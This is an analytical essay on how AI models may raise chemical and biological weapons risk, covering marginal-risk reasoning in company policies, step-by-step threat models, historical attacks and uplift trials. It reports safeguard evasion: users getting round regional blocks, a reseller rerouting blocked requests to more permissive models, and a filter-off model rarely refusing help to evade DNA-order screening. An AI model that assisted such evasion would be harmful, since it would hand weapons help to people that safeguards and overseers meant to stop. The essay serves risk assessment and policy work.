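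For experts, the larger danger is usually that AI will increase the harm each successful attack causes. Suppose expert teams make one attempt every ten years, with a 20% chance of killing 100,000 people. The expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year. If AI helps them make an agent ten times as deadly, and their chance of success stays the same, the expected harm rises to 20,000 deaths a year. An experiment that recorded only whether expert teams completed the task would show no uplift.

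Experts and novices also need different baselines. A novice without AI has textbooks, online courses and videos, while an expert has years of practice, colleagues and a laboratory. Batalis concluded that chatbots might save novices from having to find information and learn technical vocabulary, but would mostly speed up routine tasks for experts. Experts stood to gain more from biological design tools, which novices at that time were unlikely to use successfully. AI agents have probably made this division between novices and experts less sharp since then.

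Known and novel weapons also differ in how far the danger could grow. For known weapons, Anthropic fears that AI will raise novices to the level of experts. In the worst case, a great many people could do what only a few can do today, which would be terrible but can at least be described. For novel weapons, Anthropic compares AI to a team of world-class specialists assisting with a major project. In that case, the harm would not be limited by existing human skill.

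The novice and expert groups overlap, because someone who is an expert at one stage of a project may need as much help as a novice at the next. A virologist, for example, may know nothing about how to stabilise or spread an agent.

### How total risk can climb in small steps

Comparing each model only with its rivals can miss a large increase in risk that builds up in small steps. Suppose a company releases a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% compared with the best model already available, and calls the marginal risk modest. A competitor then releases a model that raises the chance by another 20%. After ten such releases, the chance is about six times what it was at the start. In the earlier example, expected harm would have risen from 1,000 deaths a year to about 6,200.

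The steps also get larger in absolute terms. The tenth release adds about 1,030 expected deaths a year, more than the entire original risk, and the company can still accurately call this a 20% increase. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can use the other's model as its baseline and report no marginal risk.

One remedy is to keep the baseline at a fixed date. Measured against the start of the series, the tenth model raises the chance of success sixfold, and a comparison with only the ninth would miss most of that increase. But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much any one company could reduce the risk. If the tenth company withheld its model, the chance of success would still be about five times the original.

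Companies can also report marginal and absolute risk together. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 risk report and gave both the same rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Its next report came out on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes with approval that this report also covers both kinds of risk.

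However, Anthropic uses "absolute" in an unusual sense. In the February report, it means the risk that would exist across the industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This is a useful test of whether a company's behaviour would be safe if everyone copied it, but it leaves out rivals with worse filters. Anthropic could therefore honestly rate absolute risk as low while the actual total was high.

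Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if its competitors did not make similar ones.

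The new policy accepts marginal-risk arguments but requires Anthropic to be more open about using them. Anthropic must acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its own contribution is limited. If the risk across the industry is high and the company goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the argument plays a major part in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

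GovAI's reviewers worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they still preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. That seems right, but honesty doesn't stop the risk from rising, since a report can accurately describe a sixfold increase while every model stays on the market. Anthropic does promise to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors have stronger safeguards. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition applies. It would prefer outside bodies to oversee all the leading developers, which would allow someone to act on the total risk.

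### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a related problem, in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards than OpenAI would require. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, but only after it has "rigorously" confirmed what happened and judged that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this claim. OpenAI's planned revision of the framework may alter the clause.

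The case for the clause is that strict filters block some legitimate biologists and security researchers along with attackers. If attackers can get the same help from a competitor, OpenAI's filters may prevent few attacks while pushing legitimate customers towards the product with weaker safeguards. Having a written rule with public conditions is also better than a company silently abandoning its safeguards under commercial pressure.

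The first objection to the clause is that it assumes a second weak product adds little risk. Suppose attackers can get past the rival's safeguards on one day in ten and past OpenAI's on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, at least one of the two products is open to misuse on about 11% of days. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that they fail on one day in twenty, that figure rises to 14.5%. OpenAI's safeguards would still fail half as often as the rival's, which satisfies the clause's requirement that they be more protective. OpenAI decides whether the increase is "meaningful", and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

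If several companies adopted the same rule, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful developer. The clause doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

It is also hard to confirm what a rival does. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapons filters were off, over eleven months ending in April 2026. A competitor that relied on Anthropic's published description of its safeguards would have had the wrong baseline during those months.

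Rivals may also influence OpenAI's decisions in ways that the conditions in section 4.3 do not cover. Under another part of the framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group must consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's dangerous model could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look adequate without any formal change to the requirements, and OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgement only when the requirements change.

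## From a model's help to mass casualties: the steps between

The expected-harm formula uses a single number for an attacker's chance of success, which is the product of the chances of completing each step in the attack. AI may help a lot with one step and hardly at all with the next. A threat model tests whether a risk is realistic by listing the steps, identifying who takes them and estimating how often people complete each one.

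A chemical or biological attack involves roughly these steps. Someone has to want to kill a great many people and prefer this method to guns or bombs. They need a plan, and they have to acquire material and equipment, produce the agent and deliver it to the victims in a form that still works. They also have to escape detection throughout, and the longer the work takes, the more likely a neighbour, a supplier or the police are to notice.

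Evidence about a model usually concerns only one or two of these steps. A chatbot's ability to write a competent plan is evidence about planning, but the person with the plan may still be unable to produce anything.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker has already decided to act and faces five steps. The chances in this table are invented.

| Step | Chance of getting through | Effect on the total if AI made the step certain |
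|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 2 times as high |
| Acquiring material | 0.5 | 2 times |
| Escaping detection | 0.2 | 5 times |
| Production | 0.1 | 10 times |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 5 times |

Multiplying the chances gives 0.001, so one such attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI makes planning certain to succeed, the overall chance only doubles, to 2 in 1,000. If AI raises the chance of success at production from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall chance rises ninefold, to 9 in 1,000. Most attempts fail at production, and a test of how well a model writes plans would not measure how much it helps with that step.

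When a model helps with several steps, the gains multiply. Raising the chance of successful production from 0.1 to 0.9 and of successful delivery from 0.2 to 0.8 makes overall success 36 times as likely, bringing it to 3.6%. Defences multiply in the same way, so if suppliers' checks halve the chance of acquiring material, they halve the overall chance of success, however much the model helps with the other steps.

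This arithmetic wrongly assumes that the steps are independent. Someone who gets through the hardest laboratory work is probably more capable or more stubborn than the average attacker, and therefore more likely to manage the delivery as well, so multiplying the average chances gives too low a total. As an extreme case, suppose one attacker in ten always succeeds at both of two steps and the other nine always fail at both. The average chance at each step is 1 in 10, so multiplying gives 1 in 100, but the true chance of getting through both is 1 in 10. Estimating the chance at each step only for attackers who have passed the earlier ones corrects the error. If they passed by luck rather than skill, this estimate will be the same as the average.

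Other links between steps lower the total. A bigger team has more skills, but also more people who might talk. A hidden laboratory is harder for the police to find, but also harder to keep clean. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* points out that such difficulties interact, and that someone in an improvised laboratory might not understand for weeks why the work keeps failing. For lone attackers, who differ enormously in ability, the links that raise the total probably have the larger effect, so multiplying the averages for each step is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it.

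### Righetti's model of a lone attacker

Righetti applied this method to one narrow scenario, in which one to five people, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to improve their chances.

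The study identifies three technical barriers and proposes a test result for each that would show AI had lowered it.

| Barrier | Difficulty today | Result that would show AI had lowered it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a virus that would cause an epidemic | Hard | An expert team produces a design that most judges on a national security panel think likely to compare with COVID-19 |
| Obtaining materials and running the operation undetected | Medium | In a randomised trial, science graduates with AI write an attack plan in two weeks that such a panel scores at 7 out of 9 on average |
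| Laboratory skill | Hard | In a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months |

In an exercise that Mouton and colleagues ran in 2023, teams of three with only the internet scored 3.5 out of 9 for planning. The experts Righetti interviewed preferred to think of several imperfect layers, each of which stops some attackers. They mostly denied that any one barrier stops every attempt today.

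Righetti then estimated how many people could complete the steps and how many would try. The arrows show how those estimates would change if AI met the laboratory and operational thresholds without added safeguards.

| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
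| Would also manage the operational steps | 67% | 26–33% | 26–33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million capable people | 0.3 (no change) | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The study's summary describes the operational figures as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but its calculation treats them as success rates. Righetti puts the chance that a released virus starts an epidemic at 20%, and the average toll of an epidemic at 2.5 million.

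Simulations across the full ranges of these estimates give a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year at present, and about 2,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying the central estimates doesn't give exactly these results because the ranges are wide and skewed. If the two AI thresholds are met, the chance rises to about 1% and expected deaths to 14,000 a year. If AI also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the chance would rise to 1.3%, but expected deaths would reach 52,000 a year because the average epidemic would kill 10 million people.

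The 90% range around the figure of 14,000 is about 1,200 to 305,000. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. The whole group's median rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000 when AI met the first two thresholds. The specialists' median rose much less, from 5,000 to 7,000.

Righetti concludes that AI at this level would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This conclusion is defensible, but the extra 12,000 deaths a year are a long-run average.

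The model is more useful for showing which steps matter. The expected toll stays below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of them willing to try rises to one per million. If both rise, it exceeds 100,000. The danger is therefore greatest if AI both makes the work easier and makes more people willing to try it.

Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the required effort doubles, so of those who put in a month, 32% last three months and 8% last a year. The few science graduates who could succeed today would mostly be those who kept at it for a year or more. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people finish the work in three to six months, because few last longer.

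The study leaves out terrorist organisations, states and weapons that don't spread from person to person, so its total is probably a lower bound for biological risk. For the scenario it does cover, the estimate of intent is the weakest part.

### Where past attackers failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had far more money and people than a lone attacker. It spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction, according to the estimate Righetti uses. It tried and failed to make biological agents, including anthrax. Contamination may have ruined its production of one toxin, and its attempts to spray the toxin also failed.

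The cult then turned to the nerve agent sarin and managed to produce it. Its attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and severely injured 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The toll could have been in the hundreds or thousands if the cult had spread the agent as originally planned, but it never worked out how and where to do so. Aum's biological work failed at production and delivery, and its chemical attack fell short at delivery. Most tests of AI and biological risk concentrate on design and production. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies pandemic risks, told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well.

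The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher. If Ivins sent them, he already had the skill, material and laboratory through his career, and an AI model would have added little. The toll was small partly because the attacker used letters, which contained only about five grams of anthrax. Righetti doubts that a lone attacker could produce and process enough for a mass-casualty attack. It is also unclear whether the sender wanted to kill on that scale, so the letters may not have been a failed attempt at mass murder.

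Even the Soviet Union struggled to reproduce one of its own biological weapons at a new site. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former weapons scientists from the Soviet and American programmes. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she describes what happened when Soviet planners moved production of an existing anthrax weapon to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. The plant received samples and extensive written protocols, but its staff couldn't make the weapon until some of the original scientists came to work alongside them. Adapting the process to the new site then took another three years. The whole effort took five years, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

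Vector, a new Soviet institute, recruited leading smallpox experts but needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from people who already knew it. American veterans thought they had needed about two decades. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts only the Soviet Union and the United States as having succeeded in developing biological weapons, and calls even their success limited.

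These cases are good evidence that written instructions and money are not enough, but weaker evidence about a lone attacker in 2026. Biological methods have become simpler since the Soviet programme ended. A military programme also needs a weapon that it can manufacture in bulk, store and use reliably, while someone releasing a contagious virus might need none of that. Righetti's interviewees disagreed about how much of an obstacle delivery would be in such a case. The attacker also could not be sure from laboratory work alone that the virus would spread among people, a problem the Soviet anthrax plant did not have.

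### Whether AI can supply tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley concludes from this history that the main barrier is a lack of tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill. Scientists may say that cells look "happy", for example, without being able to explain what they see. Some of this knowledge belongs to individuals, some exists only in a team that has worked together, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. In her account, it also transfers poorly between agents. Years of work with anthrax are little help with plague, so a group that switches agents after a failure has to start again.

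She doubts that AI removes the barrier. A novice can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, and even correct advice is only more written instruction, which someone still has to adapt to local equipment, supplies and conditions. George Mason University (2024) summarises her related argument that new tools require new expertise to solve the problems they create. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because covert groups tend to organise themselves in ways that hinder learning.

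Her interviews also suggest that experts forget how much they know. She once asked a Russian weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. The scientist thought it would be easy. She then asked the scientist to describe every stage, and by the end the scientist no longer thought so.

SecureBio agrees that the need for tacit knowledge has historically hindered biological weapons, as it wrote in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, but it disagrees about how much of that knowledge only people can supply. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes its Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about ambiguous results and failed experiments, the sort of problem that virologists usually solve through experience and conversations with colleagues. According to TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists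 with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas of expertise, while OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 43.8%.

Götting argues that people call this knowledge tacit because they can't remember so many scattered facts without years of experience to connect them, whereas a language model can. If that is right, much of what looked like manual skill was a matter of remembering and connecting facts, and anyone with a subscription can now use a model for that.

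The disagreement is partly about what "tacit knowledge" means. The test shows that models can put into words much that virologists had thought nobody could. It doesn't show that a novice can notice a problem, describe it accurately enough for the model to help, or follow the advice. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explicitly objects to defining tacit knowledge as a set of tips that scientists could write down, which is roughly the part that a written test can measure.

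Stepnogorsk suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. The plant first needed knowledge from visiting scientists, and a good model might replace some of those visits. It then needed three years of trial and error on site. A model might reduce the number of failed trials, but somebody would still have to run the rest. SecureBio's evidence therefore makes the production step look easier than the Soviet record implies, though laboratory trials with real novices are needed to show how much easier. The evidence has little bearing on large-scale production or on running a team in secret.

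### Why so few people try

US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, as Transformer notes, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism worldwide between 1970 and 2019. If thousands of people have the skill to attack and almost none do, perhaps lack of skill was never the main obstacle, and spreading the skill more widely will change little.

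The wish to cause an epidemic is probably rare. Most terrorists want attention or political change rather than the largest possible number of deaths. A contagious disease also kills people on the attacker's own side, and bombs are effective and easier to make. Al-Qaeda and Islamic State both directed their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person.

However, a few ideologies do welcome mass death, and lone attackers have fewer friends they would want to protect. Others may hold back only because weapons of mass destruction seem out of reach, and Batalis thought chatbots might attract these people. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* adds that large economic shifts could create more disgruntled people, although it also says that public discussion treats AI-enabled weapons as more imminent than practitioners do.

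Public records may miss many attempts. Published cases involving the poison ricin in the United States come to about one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year intended to use it.

The absence of attempts so far puts only a loose limit on how many specialists would try to cause an epidemic. On Righetti's central figures, about 20,000 biologists with PhDs could make and release an epidemic virus today. If 0.3 per million of them tried each year, there would be one attempt roughly every 170 years, so we wouldn't expect to have seen one yet. If they were ten times as willing, there would be one about every 17 years, and there would still be about a one in six chance of seeing none in 30 years. The record rules out the idea that a substantial minority of virologists are would-be mass murderers, but we can't use it to distinguish between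 rates that differ tenfold. That difference matters a great deal if the number of capable people is about to grow. The record also covers only past specialists, and a larger, more varied population might behave differently.

### Five biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, provides some rare evidence about who actually seeks this kind of help. It describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons:

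- A reseller gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. One grant application proposed making the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.
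- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned the ways in which orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was new painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules could also have served as starting points for paralysing agents.
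- A researcher working for a national programme redesigned several toxins by computer, and told Claude to keep the descriptions of some of the material vague in progress reports.

Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant any harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. It found that they had got around its regional restrictions, that several had links to state or military institutions, and that the bird flu group probably had physical samples of the virus, but it could not establish what the research was for. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

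Scientists may not know that their work is for a weapon. According to Anthropic, most of the thousands of researchers at Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons organisation, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

Outside reviewers drew more alarming conclusions from the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. His description goes further than the published evidence. Any scientist in a blocked country has to evade the restrictions to use Claude, so evasion is weak evidence of a weapons programme, and research on dangerous viruses also serves vaccine development. The military institute and the deliberately vague progress reports are more suspicious, but neither proves that the work was for weapons. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions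 in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

The cases also don't show that AI brought anyone much closer to a weapon. Anthropic's filters restricted the bird flu researcher to its weakest models, which helped mainly with data analysis and study design, and Anthropic judged that help to be limited. The filters also blocked the original chikungunya requests, but the reseller regained access within days and began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models. In the other three cases, the filters did little to stop Claude from helping. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were trained researchers whose work is also useful for medicine. The company now argues that it can offer such capabilities safely only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

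All five cases involved trained scientists, and most of the biosecurity experts whom Transformer interviewed also worried more about skilled attackers than about novices. Scientists with a laboratory, samples and colleagues have already passed several of the steps at which a novice would fail. However, Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which probably excluded clumsy requests that a filter blocked at once, so we can't tell from them how many novices also tried.

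Righetti's figures suggest that AI could change who the likely attackers are. Multiplying the central estimates gives biologists with PhDs about 70% of the expected attempts by capable lone attackers today. If AI met the laboratory and operational thresholds, their share would fall to about a fifth, even though their own numbers would double, because so many science graduates would also become capable attackers. The calculation excludes state programmes, which already have experts.

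## What experiments on novices and experts show

If AI does shift the danger from specialists towards science graduates, it will do so by making people with little laboratory experience much better at laboratory work. Experiments that measure this directly are slow and rare, so most of the evidence comes from quicker tests that are less like the real task.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
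|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | A model answers written questions | Whether the model has the knowledge | Whether an untrained person could use it |
| Red teaming | Experts try to draw harmful help from a model | The worst help a skilled user can extract | Whether a novice would know what to ask |
| Planning trials | People write attack plans with or without AI, and experts grade them | Whether AI improves plans on paper | Whether anyone could carry them out |
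| Computer-based tasks | People or AI agents analyse data or design DNA | Whether AI improves the work biologists do on computers | Physical work |
| Wet-lab trials | People handle cells and DNA with or without AI | Whether AI changes what people can physically make | Buying materials, secrecy, delivery, the dangerous agent itself |

The tests at the top of the table are better at ruling out danger than at proving it, because a high score shows only that a model has the knowledge. A model that can't answer questions about virology can't teach anyone virology, so a low score used to be good evidence of low risk. The evaluation group METR points out that companies could rely on low scores until models began to beat experts on most biology benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models.

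### Question sets and red teaming

In 2025, o3 scored about twice as high as the average virologist on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. It also beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties. That result made it hard to argue that chatbots just repeat textbooks.

Scores like this depend a good deal on how the questions are asked. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised test of biology research skills, requires models to give open answers and find information in papers and files. Models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original version, so some of the earlier success probably came from the easier question format. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, goes further, with 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. Older benchmarks mostly used charts and images that scientists had chosen for publication, while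 everyday laboratory work is full of failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra had improved on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but still fell short in some areas.

Red teamers look for the worst case. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model, including a version with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct jump. The more important finding was that, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused to help with evading the screening of DNA orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused all along.

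SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. That is enough time to question a model thoroughly, but not to teach a novice to grow human cells.

### Planning trials, 2023 to 2026

The first trials to compare people with and without AI tested planning. In an exercise run at the research organisation RAND in 2023 and published in 2024, Mouton and colleagues had 36 people plan biological attacks in teams of three. Judges found no significant difference in viability between plans written with a language model and plans written with only the internet. Teams using one model did slightly better than the internet-only teams, and teams using another did slightly worse. With twelve plans to compare, the exercise could have detected only a very large effect. Participants also complained that the models kept refusing to help.

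*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, discusses this alongside OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which 100 participants showed at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy. In December 2024, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues surveyed the literature in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. They concluded that models at the time posed no immediate risk and that the available studies were often speculative or methodologically weak.

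That was a fair reading in 2024, but it is now out of date. The models in the RAND exercise are about three years old, and most later tests of planning and computer work have found clear gains. The complaint about weak methods holds up better, because several of the later trials are also small and the companies that ran them have published only some of the details.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 shows the problem. The 63% that AI users scored, against 25% for people with only the internet, amounted to a 2.53-fold uplift. Anthropic's threshold was 2.8. The result was therefore a near miss, and every plan still contained critical failures. But earlier uplift trials, as Zhang and colleagues note in a study discussed below, had as few as eight to ten participants. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been a 2.9-fold uplift and over the line.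 No trial of that size can tell 2.5 from 2.8. (Anthropic gave the model a stricter safety classification anyway, partly because of these trials.)

Another difficulty with grading plans is that graders add up points for the parts of a plan. A plan can earn 63% and still have no chance of working, because an attack fails if any essential part fails.

Trials with experts have also found gains. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of biologists with PhDs by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of students by 0.25, though neither change was statistically significant. In 2025, Anthropic found that biologists with PhDs scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote protocols for virology work and for catastrophic scenarios.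 Among 33 participants, those with AI earned 64% of the available marks and those without it earned 37%. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

The ratio in that last trial, about 1.7, is lower than the 2.53 for Opus 4, partly because people who already score 37% can't improve more than 2.7-fold. The two trials also used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show whether experts or novices gained more.

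### Work that happens on a computer

Besides physical lab work, making a virus requires someone to choose DNA sequences, design the pieces to order and interpret results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with this kind of problem. They gave 57 people questions from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background did the written questions, switching between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who could program, did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. The models dated from the first half of 2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

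Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. This is a large effect, although five answers in six were still wrong. The most quoted result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, where participants had to pick out every true statement from a list, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert score. The results for the written questions come from ten people, so they are better evidence about the models than about how ordinary users vary.

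Models working alone usually scored even higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49% and the novices 25%. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, was an exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions, but a few participants had also found questions from that test posted in full online, which might also explain the result.

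AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53% with it and 58% without. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants had to read the right literature but not find it, which would leave less for AI to help with. The result is hard to interpret, however, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

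AI agents can now do much of this work without a novice. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests tasks that combine biology and software, reports that leading models match or exceed human experts. In one laboratory test, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. Such a robot reduces the need for manual skill, but someone still has to obtain it, load it and notice when it has gone wrong.

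### The Active Site trial

Only wet-lab trials show whether any of this carries over to laboratory work. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a pilot with ten staff of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-lab experience. They had to put a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* and get the bacteria to produce a small protein. People with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the groups were the same size, even four successes out of five against one out of five would have missed the usual standard of significance. A pilot this small is useful mainly for learning how to run a larger trial.

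*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

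Participants received goals but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included useless reagents. They could not ask anyone for help or study the tasks at home. The AI group could use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the biological filters off. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Three core tasks represented the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, joining pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and producing a harmless virus in human cells. The study also included a warm-up task in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and a task in measuring RNA. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

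| Task | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 |
| Joining DNA, or cloning (core) | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 |

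Active Site had chosen the outcome in the last row as its main measure in advance. Four people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five without it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Most experts had forecast a larger effect.

None of the differences on single tasks was statistically significant either. Cell culture came closest, as chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 5.9% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was significant (80% succeeded with AI, against 63% without). The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues did not correct for making several such comparisons, so one result near the threshold for significance is not strong evidence.

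Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into stages and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages, all except the final stage of cloning. The stages are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth stage of a task must have passed the fourth. Still, AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them, even though it did not help more of them finish.

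### How to read the null result

A trial can fail to find a significant difference because AI makes no difference or because too few people succeed for a difference to show. The second reason matters a lot in Active Site's trial, where only nine people in total completed the core tasks. Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them, and 150 people would have been enough at those rates.

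Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards how likely the trial was to detect a benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been 73%.

To get more out of the data, they combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, a method that starts from weak assumptions about the effect and updates them with the results. The model lets the evidence on one task inform the estimate for another, and it allows for some participants being more capable than others. It gave these estimates:

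- For completing the core tasks, people with AI were 1.32 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35.
- For a typical task of this kind, they were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helped at all.

The best guess is therefore that AI helped a little. In a group of 77, a ratio of 1.32 would mean one or two extra people completing the core tasks. The intervals also include the possibilities that AI had no effect, lowered success somewhat, or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after they knew how few people had succeeded, which is a reason to trust it less than the main result. However, several versions of the model gave similar answers.

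These estimates are much more informative than "no significant difference" because they make a fivefold or tenfold improvement very unlikely for people like these with the models of mid-2025. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly says that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect, but that a precise figure would need a larger sample.

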